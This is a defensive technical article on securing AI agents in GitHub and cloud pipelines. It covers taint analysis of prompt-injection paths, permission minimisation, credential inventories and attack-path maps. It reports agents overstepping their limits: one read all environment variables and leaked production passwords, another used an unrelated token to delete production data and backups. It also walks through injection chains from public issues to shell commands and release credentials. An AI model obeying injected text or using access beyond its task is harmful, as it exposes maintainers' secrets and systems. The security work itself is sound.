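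TaintAWI then builds a graph of each workflow, connecting inputs, scripts and jobs wherever data can flow between them. In the rules below, M(x) means that x is marked, x → y means that data can flow from x to y, and A is an action that uses a language model.

| Rule | Notation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Source | x is outsider-controlled ⇒ M(x) | Mark any value that an outsider can write |
| Flow | M(x) and x → y ⇒ M(y) | Mark whatever a marked value flows into |
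| Agent alert | M(x), x is a prompt of A, and A is an agent ⇒ alert | Raise an alert if marked text reaches an agent's prompt |
| Output | M(x), x is a prompt of A, and y is an output of A ⇒ M(y) | If the prompt is marked, mark what the model returns |
| Script alert | M(y), y is an output of A, y → z, and z is sensitive ⇒ alert | Raise an alert if marked output reaches a sensitive command |

The main addition is the output rule, which assumes that anyone who can write part of a prompt can influence everything the model returns. This will sometimes be too pessimistic, but a workflow file isn't enough to reliably predict which instructions a model will follow.

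TaintAWI does not treat an instruction in the prompt to ignore prompt injection as a safeguard. This is sensible because the agent reads that instruction alongside the attacker's text and may follow either.

The issue labeller in OpenAI's Codex repository shows how the rules work together:

1. Anyone can open an issue, so TaintAWI marks the title and text.
2. The workflow inserts both into the prompt of the Codex Action, so the prompt gets a mark.
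3. The Codex Action runs an agent, so TaintAWI raises an agent alert.
4. The agent's final message is an output of the same action, so TaintAWI marks it as well.
5. The message passes to a second job, which puts it in a variable and reads the labels from it. The mark follows at each step.
6. The second job uses those labels in a command that edits the issue, so TaintAWI raises a script alert.

Before reporting a path, TaintAWI looks for an access check that would keep outsiders from using it. The Codex Action has one, `allow-users`, but the labeller set it to a wildcard. The second job's condition only tested whether the first job had been skipped. Neither would stop an outsider, so TaintAWI reports both paths. With the action's default setting, only people with write access could have started the agent, and TaintAWI would have discarded both paths.

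Worty and Madder reached the pipeline that publishes Codex through the labeller, whose script alert looks minor because the command only changes labels. Their route included a sandbox escape and cache poisoning, which Wang and colleagues exclude from their analysis, so TaintAWI could flag the entry point for OpenAI but not the release credentials further along.

### What TaintAWI found

Wang and colleagues ran TaintAWI on the 13,392 workflows they had collected. The scan took about 12 minutes on one server and raised 519 alerts. They reviewed all of them and judged 496 (95.6%) exploitable. Of these, 343 were previously unknown. Other people had already reported the remaining 153, which were still unfixed.

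The researchers labelled workflows "exploitable" based on their own judgement, not on attacking them. They acknowledge that a path can be hard to use in practice, for example because a secret is missing or the workflow fails. A model might also ignore the attacker's instructions. Settling these questions requires a live test, like those Isbarov and colleagues run in temporary repositories.

Many of the workflows may not have been in active use. The researchers prioritized 187 of the 343 unknown cases, which were in repositories with at least one star (a user's bookmark on GitHub) or a record of a successful workflow run. The other 156 apparently had neither.

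In 102 of the 187 cases, the repository offered no private way to report a vulnerability, so the researchers asked its maintainers to provide one before sharing details. They formally reported the other 85 and received 26 responses. Maintainers accepted or fixed 24 cases, including two with CVE numbers in nnUNet, a medical-imaging project, and XTuner, a tool for training language models.

In 393 of the 496 cases, the workflow used GitHub's AI Inference action, which sends a prompt to a model and returns its answer as text, rather than an agent with tools. The danger came from what the workflow did with the answer. Of all 496 cases, 419 passed through a model's output into a later script, 103 reached an agent's prompt, and 26 did both.

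GitHub's template for summarising new issues had this weakness. It gave a model an issue's title and text, then pasted the model's summary into a shell command that posted it as a comment. A stranger who influenced the summary could therefore run commands in a job whose token could write to issues, even though the model had no shell access.

GitHub changed the template in late February 2026 so that the summary went into a variable first. That change did not update the copies in other projects, and 93 of TaintAWI's alerts, nearly a fifth of the total, came from the old version. The 496 cases therefore represent fewer than 496 independent mistakes, and a simple search for the old template would find many of the cases.

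A script that checks a model's answer can also check too little. In Google's example workflow for sorting issues on a schedule, a script checked the labels Gemini chose but not the issue number Gemini returned. An outsider's issue could therefore cause the workflow to relabel a different issue or a pull request. Google has since updated the example. The script should have accepted only the numbers of the issues it had given to Gemini.

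### How often workflows check who started them

Before applying its access checks, TaintAWI found 881 workflows with a path from outsiders' text to an agent or a sensitive command. It discarded 362 of these (41%) because an effective check kept outsiders from using the path. Without that step, it would have flagged all 881, of which only 56% were exploitable.

Most of the effective checks were built into the action. The action's own check blocked outsiders in 335 workflows, while maintainers had written an effective check themselves in only 56. Each figure includes the 29 workflows that had both. Maintainers who choose an action without a check therefore seldom add an effective one to their own workflow.

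The counts for five common actions show the same pattern. The last column is the number of exploitable cases divided by the number of workflows that used the action.

| Action | Built-in check on the caller | Workflows | Exploitable cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's Codex Action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Base Action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
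| Google's Gemini CLI Action | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| GitHub's AI Inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The check probably explains only part of these differences, because people use the actions for different tasks. The figure for AI Inference includes copies of GitHub's old template, for example, while the Claude Code Action usually answers trusted users who mention it. Comparing Anthropic's two actions is more useful, because both run Claude Code. The Base Action had exploitable cases at about 35 times the rate of the action with a check. People may use these two differently as well, but a gap this large supports Wang and colleagues' recommendation that developers build the check into the action and turn it on by default.

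A check in the file may also be weaker than it looks. TaintAWI excludes flaws inside an action, so it would have counted the Claude Code Action's check as effective even before Anthropic fixed the flaw RyotaK found. A maintainer's own check can also fail if it uses `github.actor` to identify a trusted bot. zizmor warns against this because the value identifies whoever last acted on the pull request, who may not have written its code.

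### Why the comparison favours TaintAWI

Wang and colleagues also ran four other tools on the same workflows. Two of them look for risky uses of AI: the Prompt Injection Scanner and Aikido's rules for OpenGrep, a program that searches code for patterns. The other two, Argus and CodeQL, are general taint analysers, so the researchers gave them TaintAWI's list of agent prompts.

| Tool | Alerts | Of the 496 exploitable cases | Of the 103 that reached an agent's prompt |
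|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 | 76% |
| Aikido's OpenGrep rules | 1,658 | 73 | 71% |
| Argus | 831 | 66 | 64% |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 | 74% |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 | 100% |

TaintAWI found more than six times as many cases as its best competitor in a comparison that favored it. All 496 cases were TaintAWI alerts that its own developers had confirmed, so it was certain to find every one. The comparison did not count any real problems that another tool found and TaintAWI missed.

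The other tools also could not follow text through a model's answer, so they could not find paths that depended on that step. The researchers chose not to add this ability to Argus and CodeQL because that would have meant rebuilding TaintAWI's main idea inside them. This choice is reasonable if the aim is to show that the rule for following text through model output matters, since TaintAWI finds only 103 of the 496 cases without it. But the choice makes the comparison a poor test of how well the other tools detect direct prompt injection, where each found between 64% and 76% of TaintAWI's cases.

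To estimate what TaintAWI had missed, the researchers checked 400 alerts that only the other tools had raised, 100 from each tool. Thirteen were real cases. TaintAWI missed them because its list of prompts and outputs and its list of sensitive commands had gaps, and because some scripts were too complicated for it to follow.

If the rate of 13 in 400 held across all of the roughly 5,700 such alerts from the other tools, about 190 would be real. Several tools may have flagged the same workflow, so the number of missed workflows could be much lower. The estimate also depends heavily on which tools produced the 13 cases, which the researchers do not report, and it leaves out any workflows that all five tools missed. TaintAWI may well find most of the unsafe workflows of this type, but the study cannot establish what share it finds.

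The same sample supports TaintAWI on false alarms. The researchers found no real case of this type in 387 of the 400 alerts, so a team using the other tools would spend much of its time investigating false ones. People stop investigating alerts that are usually wrong, and may then dismiss a real one, as Depi's customers did with Codex.

Wang and colleagues offer advice that could make unsafe workflows harder to find. They suggest that a workflow give the agent only an issue's number and let it fetch the text through a restricted command. This separates the maintainer's instructions from the stranger's text, which may help the model tell them apart. But the agent still reads the text, and TaintAWI would probably raise no alert, because the workflow file no longer connects the text to the prompt. A team that follows this advice should still treat the agent as exposed to text from strangers.

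The study also collected only workflows that call a ready-made AI action. A workflow that starts an agent from a script could have the same weakness but would not appear in these figures.

### What a workflow file cannot show

Even a perfect analysis of the file would leave out facts that determined how far attackers could get in the earlier cases.

| Missing fact | What the file may show | Why it mattered |
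|---|---|---|
| What a cloud role can do | Permission to request a login, and the role's name | UNC6426 used a deployment role to create an administrator |
| What a publishing token can publish | The name of the secret | Cline's nightly tokens could publish production releases |
| Organisation and repository settings | No permissions declared | Nx's token had the broad default |
| What happens when the job runs | A list of permitted commands | Gemini CLI ignored the list in Google's triage workflow |

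Scanners make assumptions about what they cannot check, and maintainers need to know what those assumptions are. For example, zizmor cannot determine where GitHub stores a secret, so if a job uses a protected environment, zizmor treats the job's secrets as belonging to that environment. A maintainer could therefore clear the warning by adding `environment: production` to a job, even if the publishing token is still available to the whole repository.

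Scorecard has a similar gap, but one that can cause false alarms. According to its 2024 documentation, it cannot detect whether a project has made read-only access its default on GitHub. A project whose tokens are already read-only could therefore lose points for not declaring their permissions.

poutine's *Arbitrary Code Execution from Untrusted Code Changes* warns Azure DevOps users that false positives are likely, because the pipeline file alone is not enough to confirm that an attack would work. The same is true of an agent workflow on GitHub that logs in to a cloud account, because the file does not contain the role's trust policy.

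Facts that affect a workflow's security can also change while its file stays the same. A scanner would have given the same result before and after Cline deleted the wrong npm token. To find that mistake, someone had to test the exposed token or check the registry's records, then connect the result to the workflow that used the token. Attack-path maps organise this kind of work.

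## Which permissions and readable credentials does an agent not need?

A workflow file can show that a job may take on a cloud role, but not whether the agent needs everything the role allows. To find out, a team has to compare the agent's access with its task. Cloud providers offer tools that help, but these rely on records of past use, which are a weaker guide for an agent than for a fixed script.

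### Granted, used and needed

The comparison involves three sets of permissions.

| Set | What it contains | Where a team can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Granted (G) | Everything the settings allow | Policies and settings |
| Used (U) | Everything the agent used in a logged period | Logs |
| Needed (N) | Everything the task requires | An analysis of the task |

The true excess is G − N, the permissions granted but not required for the task. Logs don't record which permissions the task requires, so the tools instead calculate G − U, the permissions granted but not used during the logged period.

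Suppose an agent that prepares releases has a role with 40 permissions, and the logs show that it used nine of them in 90 days. A tool would list the other 31 as unused. But the agent may need three of those 31 for rare jobs, such as withdrawing a faulty release, and it may have used two of the nine for something outside its task. In that case, it needs ten permissions and has 30 too many. The tool's list would miss two of those 30 and include three that the agent needs.

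The 31 permissions therefore need review before removal. If an administrator deleted them all, the agent would eventually be unable to withdraw a faulty release, and the role would still have two permissions it didn't need.

### How often a log misses a necessary permission

If uses of a permission are independent and happen at a constant average rate, the chance that none appears in a log is e^(−T/m), where T is the length of the log and m is the average time between uses. For a permission used once every 180 days on average, the chance that a 90-day log shows no use is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The table gives this chance for other log lengths and average times between uses.

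| Average time between uses | 30-day log | 90-day log | 365-day log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 37% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 180 days | 85% | 61% | 13% |
| 365 days | 92% | 78% | 37% |

These errors add up across a role. If a role has four permissions that the agent needs once every 180 days each, on average, the chance that all four appear in a 90-day log is about 2%.

Real pipelines don't follow the assumptions exactly. A 90-day log has a 50% chance of missing a job that runs exactly every 180 days, while a 365-day log would always catch it. Emergency work tends to come in clusters, so a team might withdraw three releases in one week and none for the next two years. A longer log helps with rare jobs, but it also includes access that the agent last used 11 months ago for a task it no longer does. Asking the person who runs the release process can often settle such cases faster than checking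 a log.

### When an agent uses access it did not need

Past use is decent evidence of what a fixed script needs, but an agent may use whatever access is available when something goes wrong.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported such a case in November. During a routine code review, an AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the environment variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. The assistant admitted leaking production passwords and human-resources tokens after repeatedly reading entire configuration files across ten sessions. A code review might need a setting or two from a missing file, but not production passwords.

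NHIMG, which writes about machine identity security, describes a more destructive case in which a coding agent ran into a credential error, searched its workspace, and found a long-lived token in a file unrelated to its assignment. The agent used the token to delete production data and backups. Logs would show that the delete permission had been used, so a tool that recommends removing only unused permissions would not recommend removing it.

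The code-review case raises a different problem. Reading a credential from an environment variable sends no request to the cloud provider, so the provider has nothing to log until somebody uses the credential. An audit of permissions therefore also needs a separate inventory of the credentials the agent can read.

Giving each task its own role makes it easier to spot when an agent uses access it doesn't need. If an agent labels 500 issues and requests a database password while labelling one of them, someone should read the record of that run before deciding that the agent needs the password.

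### What the permission tools record

AWS has several tools for this in IAM, its system for managing identities and permissions. IAM Access Analyzer reports unused access, including, according to AWS, unused roles, access keys and passwords, as well as services and actions that an active role hasn't used. By default, access counts as unused after 90 days without use, but AWS's *UnusedAccessConfiguration* allows any period from one to 365 days. AWS Security Hub runs the same analysis automatically, with the period fixed at 90 days, and re-evaluates active findings every 24 hours.

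AWS also reports when a role last tried to use each service and, for many services, when it last tried each management action, such as creating or deleting a resource. The service records cover at least the last 400 days in most regions, and the action records go back to 2020 for the storage service S3 and to 2023 for most other services.

A third tool, described in AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, reads up to 90 days of logs and drafts a narrower policy template with the permissions the role used. For some services, it can identify only that the role used the service, so an administrator has to choose the actions. The administrator can also replace placeholders in the template to limit actions to particular resources, such as one storage folder.

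AWS documents several blind spots in these records, and some of them concern permissions that matter a great deal in a pipeline.

| Blind spot | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| `iam:PassRole`, the permission to hand a role to an AWS service | A deployment may need it, but it can also lead to a stronger role |
| Operations on the data itself, such as reading a stored file | The records can show that a role used S3, but not that it read customer files |
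| Access that comes from other kinds of policy, such as one attached to a storage bucket | The report on last use can leave out access that the role has |
| Whether AWS allowed the request | A refused attempt can look like use |

If a deployment passes a role to CloudFormation, the drafted policy will leave out `iam:PassRole` and the next deployment may fail. An administrator in a hurry might then restore the permission for every role in the account, which could give the pipeline a route to administrator access. Limiting the permission to the one role that the deployment passes is safer.

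Refused requests matter more with agents, because a persistent agent may make many requests that its role doesn't allow. AWS includes refused requests when it drafts a policy, so an administrator who accepts the draft without checking it could grant an agent access that AWS had denied. AWS recommends its CloudTrail logs for auditing, since they record whether each request succeeded.

Google Cloud's role recommendations similarly compare a role's permissions with up to 90 days of use by default and suggest a smaller role. Google also uses machine learning to keep some unused permissions that it predicts the account will need. Teams should then remove fewer rarely used but necessary permissions by mistake, but a wrong prediction would keep permissions the account doesn't need.

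For the workflow token, GitHub's Security Lab publishes two actions, Monitor and Advisor. Monitor records the requests that a job makes to GitHub with its token and suggests a minimal `permissions` block. Advisor combines the results from several runs, so the observation period is measured in runs rather than days. Neither action covers the job's other secrets or its cloud roles. A team that uses an agent should record runs on many different issues, because the agent may call different tools for each one. The team should also choose issues it trusts, because a stranger's issue could mislead the agent into using a permission that would then appear in the recommendation.

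### What each tool can reach

An agent's permissions also depend on its tools. Many agents now get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. For example, a program called an MCP server might let an agent search a company's tickets or query a database. The agent sees a list of tools, but the server usually holds the credential they use.

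A useful inventory has a row for every tool, showing the credential it uses and what the tool can read, write or send out. The labelling agent from the first example might have these tools after a few well-meant additions.

| Tool | Credential behind it | Can read | Can write | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply labels | Workflow token | Issues | Labels | Barely |
| Comment on issues | Workflow token | Issues | Comments | Yes, on a public page |
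| Read files | None, but it has the job's access to files | Any file the job can open | Nothing | Only with another tool or through the agent's answer |
| Shell | Any credential the job can reach | Nearly anything on the runner | Nearly anything on the runner | Yes, if the network allows it |
| Ticket server (MCP) | A maintainer's personal token | Every ticket the maintainer can see | Tickets | Yes, to anyone who can read the tickets |

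The labeller needs the first tool, and it needs the second only if it also answers people. The team has to consider the rows together, because an agent with one tool that reads files and another that posts comments can publish a credential, as Daelman demonstrated with Gemini CLI.

The ticket server may offer only a search tool, while its personal token can delete whole projects. The server's restriction works as long as the agent cannot get the token. If the token is in a settings file and the agent has a shell, the agent can read it and contact the ticket system directly. An MCP server can also label its own tools as read-only, but the label doesn't restrict the credential. The inventory should therefore include what each credential allows when used without the tool.

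A server can also have credentials that nobody meant to give it. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, describes a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant for VS Code, that Wiz disclosed in June. The assistant started MCP servers without asking, using settings in any project a developer opened, and those servers received the developer's live AWS credentials. A list of only the credentials named in a server's settings could miss these, so the team also has to check which environment variables each server receives when it starts.

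NVIDIA's red team spent six months testing AI agents for weaknesses. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that several agents held one person's credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network. NVIDIA recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the person using it. A triage agent's user may be a stranger, so this rule would leave the agent with very few permissions.

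The team also found that tools for writing files can often be used to run code. If an agent can edit a startup script or the file that lists its MCP servers, another program may later run what the agent wrote. The "can write" column should therefore list where each tool can write, and those places should not include any file that another program executes.

### Which credentials the agent can read

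An agent can use a service it has no tool for if it finds a password for that service. NVIDIA's testers found tokens in code repositories, configuration files, command histories and environment variables. *OWASP Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks Explained* (McDaniel, 2026) adds build logs and the layers of container images, which package a program with the files it needs. Deleting a credential in a later layer doesn't remove it from the earlier one.

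The inventory is most accurate if a maintainer runs it in a trusted copy of the job, at the point where the agent would start and under the agent's account. It should list the names and locations of credentials without printing their values, which would expose them in the audit log.

| Place | How credentials get there | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Programs save logins, and developers put keys in settings | Every file the agent's account can open, plus the project's history |
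| Environment variables | Workflows pass secrets to steps this way | The names of all variables in the agent's step |
| Process memory | Other programs hold keys while they run | Which programs the agent's account can inspect, and which secrets each one receives |
| Logs and transcripts | Commands and error messages can contain keys | Build logs, job summaries and saved agent sessions |

Defenders can look for readable credentials in the same places that malware does. Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, analysed malware that searches for more than 80 environment variables and more than 130 file paths, including the usual locations for AWS, SSH and npm credentials.

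They should also check older versions of the project for credentials. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (Help Net Security, 2026), a sponsored article by GitGuardian's McDaniel, describes a test in which researchers planted nine credentials in configuration files, old commits and side branches for an AI agent to find. GitHub's standard checkout step copies only the latest commit by default, but an agent with a shell and network access can fetch the rest of a public project's history.

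Environment variables are easier to list, though their names may not show what the credentials in them can do. NVIDIA considers environment variables a reasonable place for secrets when only the team's own code runs in the container, but not when an agent in the container can run commands.

Process memory is the hardest place to check. The program that runs a GitHub job can hold secrets in memory even if the workflow gives them only to a later step. An ordinary account may not be able to read that memory, but GitHub's hosted Linux runners let a job use administrator rights without a password. A team that doesn't remove those rights from the agent should assume the agent can read every secret on the machine. Running the agent in a separate job that never receives the release credentials is safer still.

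Agents also create new places for credentials to leak. When a user approves a command and tells Claude Code not to ask again, it saves the whole command in a settings file, including any password in it. Developers have published these files with their code. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials across 1,994 public repositories.

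Sources disagree on the breakdown. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and another 1,160 in places such as project history and saved agent conversations. The Hacker News instead gives 1,122 as the number of public copies of the settings file. Both accounts support adding agent settings and transcripts to the inventory.

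A team can also test what an agent reads. The developer Roleke put realistic fake secrets into six projects and logged every message that Codex and Claude Code sent to their model providers. When the prompt asked for help setting up the project, every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. That prompt gave the agents a reason to open configuration files, so an agent labeling an issue would probably send secrets less often. A secret sent to a model provider has left the machine, though this is less serious than posting it in public.

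Once the inventory is complete, the team can check which step uses each credential and move any that the agent doesn't use out of its reach. NVIDIA recommends a secrets manager, a service that gives a credential only to the program that needs it. For tasks that require a credential, NVIDIA recommends a short-lived token with narrow permissions, which the team revokes when the task is finished. The model key is harder to remove because the agent can't work without it, but a separate program can hold the key and add it to the agent's requests.

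### How to remove access and restore it if necessary

Teams hesitate to remove unused permissions because doing so may break something. Sonrai Security's *Is AWS Access Analyzer a Solution for Unused Identities?* says most organisations disable an unused identity, wait a week and then delete it. Sonrai, which sells a rival product, calls this process "never-ending" when a company has thousands of findings.

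A week is also too short to reveal a rare need. Under the earlier assumptions, a permission needed every 180 days on average has only about a 4% chance of coming up during that week. The wait will catch daily and weekly jobs, but for rarer ones the team has to rely on restoring access quickly. For the release agent with 31 unused permissions, removal could go like this:

1. Save a copy of the current policy and name a person who can restore it.
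2. Ask the people who run the releases about rare jobs, such as withdrawing a release or replacing an expired key, and rehearse those jobs in a test account.
3. Block the permissions without deleting them. In AWS, an explicit denial overrides a grant, so an administrator can put all the denials in one policy and remove that policy to undo them.
4. Watch for refused requests, and have a person check whether the task really needed each one.
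5. Delete the old grants after the rare jobs have run successfully, either in earnest or in a rehearsal.

A team with too many findings can start with the permissions that lead furthest towards release credentials or a cloud account.

AWS suggests attaching the drafted policy and then removing any broader ones. AWS combines the permissions from all of a role's policies, so the new policy restricts nothing until the broader ones are removed.

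The agent must not be able to restore its own access. If its role can edit policies, it might remove the restriction when a request is denied and continue. A person outside the pipeline should approve restoring access, preferably for only a few hours at first, so that an emergency doesn't make the permission permanent again.

The team should revoke a leaked credential immediately rather than remove it gradually, even if a release fails as a result, and then test that it no longer works. Help Net Security describes a case Microsoft disclosed in November, in which an AI agent searched public GitHub for secrets, found one and used it to sign in to a company's Microsoft cloud account. The agent began taking data from the company's store of keys five minutes after the search started. Sonar, citing a Verizon report, gives 94 days as the median time to deal with a secret leaked in a public repository.

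## How can separate weaknesses be joined into a map of attack paths?

To find out which excess permissions lead to release credentials or a cloud account, a team has to record what each permission would let an attacker do next. Security researchers call this record an attack graph. Its points are identities, credentials and systems. A connection runs from one point to another if someone who controls the first could gain control of the second. An attack path is a route along these connections.

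Researchers developed attack graphs for office networks more than 20 years ago. The same logic works for pipelines, but the connections are different.

### How rules produce the map

Professional testers used to draw attack graphs by hand, which becomes impractical beyond about 100 points. Sheyner, Wing and colleagues automated the work in a 2002 paper included in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004). They wrote each step an intruder might take as a rule with preconditions, which must be true before the step, and effects, which are true after it. One of the four rules in their small example was an ordinary remote login between machines that trust each other, so the method can cover misuse of normal access as well as software flaws.

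A rule for a pipeline might look like this:

- **Preconditions:** the attacker controls a job, the job has `id-token: write`, and a cloud role's trust policy accepts the job.
- **Effect:** the attacker has the role.

MulVAL, a later tool by Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), starts with facts about a network's settings and known flaws. It applies every rule whose preconditions are true, adds the effects to its facts, and repeats. If Rₖ is everything known to be true after k rounds, then:

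Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {effects of every rule whose preconditions are all in Rₖ}

The process stops when a round adds no new facts. It always stops, because the number of possible facts is limited and MulVAL never removes one. Never removing facts amounts to assuming that attackers keep any access they gain.

That assumption makes the calculation much faster. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) tried Sheyner's tool on a network of ten machines with five flaws each. It took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million connections, because each point described the state of the whole network. In their own graphs, each point described a single fact, and they could map networks of 1,000 machines.

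Attackers can lose access in a pipeline, for instance when a job ends and its workflow token expires, so a map that ignores expiry will include some paths that are too slow to use. This is acceptable because Lisichkin showed with Gemini CLI that an attacker can make a job wait while they use its token.

### "All of these" and "any of these"

An attack graph has to distinguish conditions an attacker needs together from alternatives that each work alone. In the cloud-role rule, the attacker needs all three preconditions. But if both a triage job and a nightly job can take the role, control of either job is enough.

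This difference determines how much a team has to fix. Removing `id-token: write` from the triage job stops that job from assuming the role, even if the trust policy stays too broad. The role is still reachable through the nightly job until the team fixes that job too.

Rules can also form loops. For example, an attacker who controls an account can change its programs, and can use those changes to take over the same account. Neither step explains how the attacker first got in, so a program that draws attack paths has to ignore circular explanations. Ou, Boyer and McQueen found that deleting every connection that closes a loop can also delete real paths.

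Early tools helped administrators decide what to fix. When Ou and colleagues ran MulVAL on part of a real network with 700 users, the scanner found four flaws on the workstations. Only one gave an outsider a path to protected files. The other three required an account on the machines, which only trusted people had. The administrators fixed the flaw that outsiders could use and avoided a restart that the other fixes would have required.

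MulVAL can also test what would happen if someone discovered a new flaw. On a simulated network of 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, it tested every pair of hypothetical flaws in 273 seconds. This method suits agents because a team can add the fact that a stranger controls the triage agent and see which attack paths follow, without first finding a prompt injection that works on the current model.

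### What a pipeline map has to record

A map of an agent pipeline needs at least seven kinds of connection.

| Connection | Meaning | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Can trigger | A person or job can start a workflow | Workflow events, checks on the caller, and tokens with `actions: write` |
| Can steer | Someone's text can influence an agent or a job that uses its answer | Prompts, and the issues, files and web pages the agent reads |
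| Can read a secret | A job or agent can obtain a credential | Workflow files and an inventory of the runner |
| Can write shared state | A job can leave something that another job will use | Caches, branches, stored build files and self-hosted runners |
| Can take a role | A job can log in to a cloud account | `id-token: write` and the role's trust policy |
| Can grant permissions | An identity can make itself or another identity more powerful | Permissions policies and boundaries |
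| Can publish | A credential can release software to users | The package registry's settings |

Cline's chain is a useful test of this list because it needs five of its seven items: trigger, steer, write shared state, read a secret and publish. If a map left out any of them, it would not show the complete path from an issue to a production release.

### Three paths and how to cut them

Suppose a company has an agent that triages public issues, a nightly job that publishes test versions, and a cloud role for deployments. Its team finds seven connections:

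- outsider → triage job
- triage job → cache
- cache → nightly job
- nightly job → publishing token
- nightly job → deploy role
- triage job → deploy role
- deploy role → cloud administrator

The team wants to protect the publishing token and the cloud administrator role. The search starts with the outsider, and the first round of rules adds the triage job. The second adds the cache and the deploy role, the third adds the nightly job and the cloud administrator role, and the fourth adds the publishing token. A fifth round adds nothing, so the search ends with both targets reachable.

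There are three paths:

1. Outsider → triage job → cache → nightly job → publishing token
2. Outsider → triage job → cache → nightly job → deploy role → cloud administrator
3. Outsider → triage job → deploy role → cloud administrator

A cut is a set of connections whose removal leaves no attack path to a given target. The table shows what several changes would achieve.

| Connections removed | Can an outsider reach the token? | Can an outsider reach the administrator? |
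|---|---|---|
| Outsider → triage job | No | No |
| Triage job → deploy role | Yes | Yes |
| Triage job → cache | No | Yes |
| Deploy role → cloud administrator | Yes | No |
| Triage job → cache, and triage job → deploy role | No | No |

Closing the triage job to outsiders cuts all three paths. If the company needs public triage, it has to remove at least two connections instead, because the path to the token and the short path to the administrator share only the public trigger.

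Removing only the connection from the triage job to the deploy role would leave both targets reachable, because the nightly job can take the same role. This connection probably looks like the worst finding because it gives a stranger's agent direct access to the cloud.

The best first step is to remove the triage job's access to both the cache and the role, since it needs neither to sort issues. Removing other pairs of permissions would also work. For instance, the company could take away the nightly job's publishing token and the deploy role's ability to create administrators, but the nightly job could then no longer publish.

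A careful team may want to make more than the smallest cut. If another job that handles strangers' text can write to the cache, blocking the triage job won't protect the nightly build. Stopping the nightly job from restoring the cache would protect it, though its builds would take longer. Limiting what the deploy role can grant would also help against an intruder who steals a developer's token and bypasses the triage job.

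Computers can quickly find the fewest connections to remove to break every attack path in a simple map like this one, even a large one. The problem is harder when one change removes many connections at once, as a new default for every workflow token might. Sheyner, Wing and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of attack types to block is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. Sheyner and Wing's *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* therefore uses standard methods that find approximate answers. A team can do something similar by repeatedly choosing the change that breaks the most remaining paths for the least disruption.

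### Which connections current tools collect

PMapper, an open-source tool from NCC Group, maps how users and roles in AWS can gain each other's access. BloodHound, from SpecterOps, began with company directories and now covers several other systems. Cartography, an open-source project, records cloud and software accounts in a database that users can search for paths.

The table compares them using the seven connections. "Not listed" means that Cartography's release notes and published schema do not mention the connection.

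| Connection | PMapper | BloodHound | Cartography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can trigger | No | One risky kind of pull request workflow | Not listed |
| Can steer | No | No | Not listed |
| Can read a secret | No pipeline secrets | Yes, by the secret's name | Secrets that a workflow file uses |
| Can write shared state | No | Branches and some self-hosted runners, but not caches | People and teams that can write to a repository |
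| Can take a role | Between identities in AWS | From GitHub to AWS or Azure | Within AWS |
| Can grant permissions | In AWS | In GitHub and AWS | Records AWS policies for the user to interpret |
| Can publish | No | No package registries | Not listed |

BloodHound has the most detailed coverage of GitHub. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) announced this coverage in March. Permission to write to a repository doesn't always let someone change its main branch, so BloodHound checks the branch's protection rules and their exceptions before it draws a connection. This means it automatically handles some cases where several conditions must all hold at once.

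BloodHound also connects GitHub to the cloud. SpecterOps' *Repository can assume this cloud identity via OIDC federation* describes a connection from a repository, branch or environment to a role in AWS or Azure. By July, BloodHound also covered AWS itself. SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026) lists five kinds of AWS policy that can interact. Together, these features are suited to mapping intrusions like UNC6426's, which went from a GitHub account to a deployment role and then to an administrator.

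Coverage is much weaker for agents. SpecterOps' *GH_CanPwnRequest* describes the connection BloodHound uses to show that an outsider can run code in a workflow. This connection applies only to workflows that use `pull_request_target` and fetch the outsider's code, so it would not cover an agent that reads public issues.

SpecterOps also publishes a full list of BloodHound's GitHub connections in version 1.4.0 of its schema. The list doesn't include caches, AI agents or package registries. In the Cline case, it would cover the nightly job's access to its publishing tokens but not the route from a public issue to that job. It also lacks a connection for a job whose token can start another workflow, which was the step from triage to a stronger token in Gemini CLI.

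BloodHound records when one job must run after another, but describes this as "ordering only, not an access path". That is usually right for fixed scripts but wrong for agent workflows like OpenAI's Codex labeller, where one job uses another's answer. A map for agents needs to connect all such jobs.

Cartography's coverage of GitHub has grown recently. An older copy of its *Github Schema* mainly records people, teams and their roles in repositories. Version 0.127.0 added support for GitHub Actions, according to NewReleases' *github cartography-cncf/cartography 0.127.0*, and NewReleases' *github cartography-cncf/cartography 0.129.0* lists a feature that reads actions, secrets and permissions from workflow files. Users would still have to write the rules that turn these facts into attack paths.

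Other products are starting to include agents. BeyondTrust's *Identity Security Insights 26.05* adds connections for roles that can change the tools and data available to agents on Google's Vertex AI. Someone with such a role could quietly give an agent a tool that sends data out. These connections are closer to "can steer", but they cover people who change an agent's settings, not strangers who write issues.

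BloodHound's OpenGraph format lets users add their own points and connections, so a team could add the agents, caches and registries that matter to its releases. For a small project, an afternoon's work in a spreadsheet may be enough.

### Rules for dangerous combinations of tools

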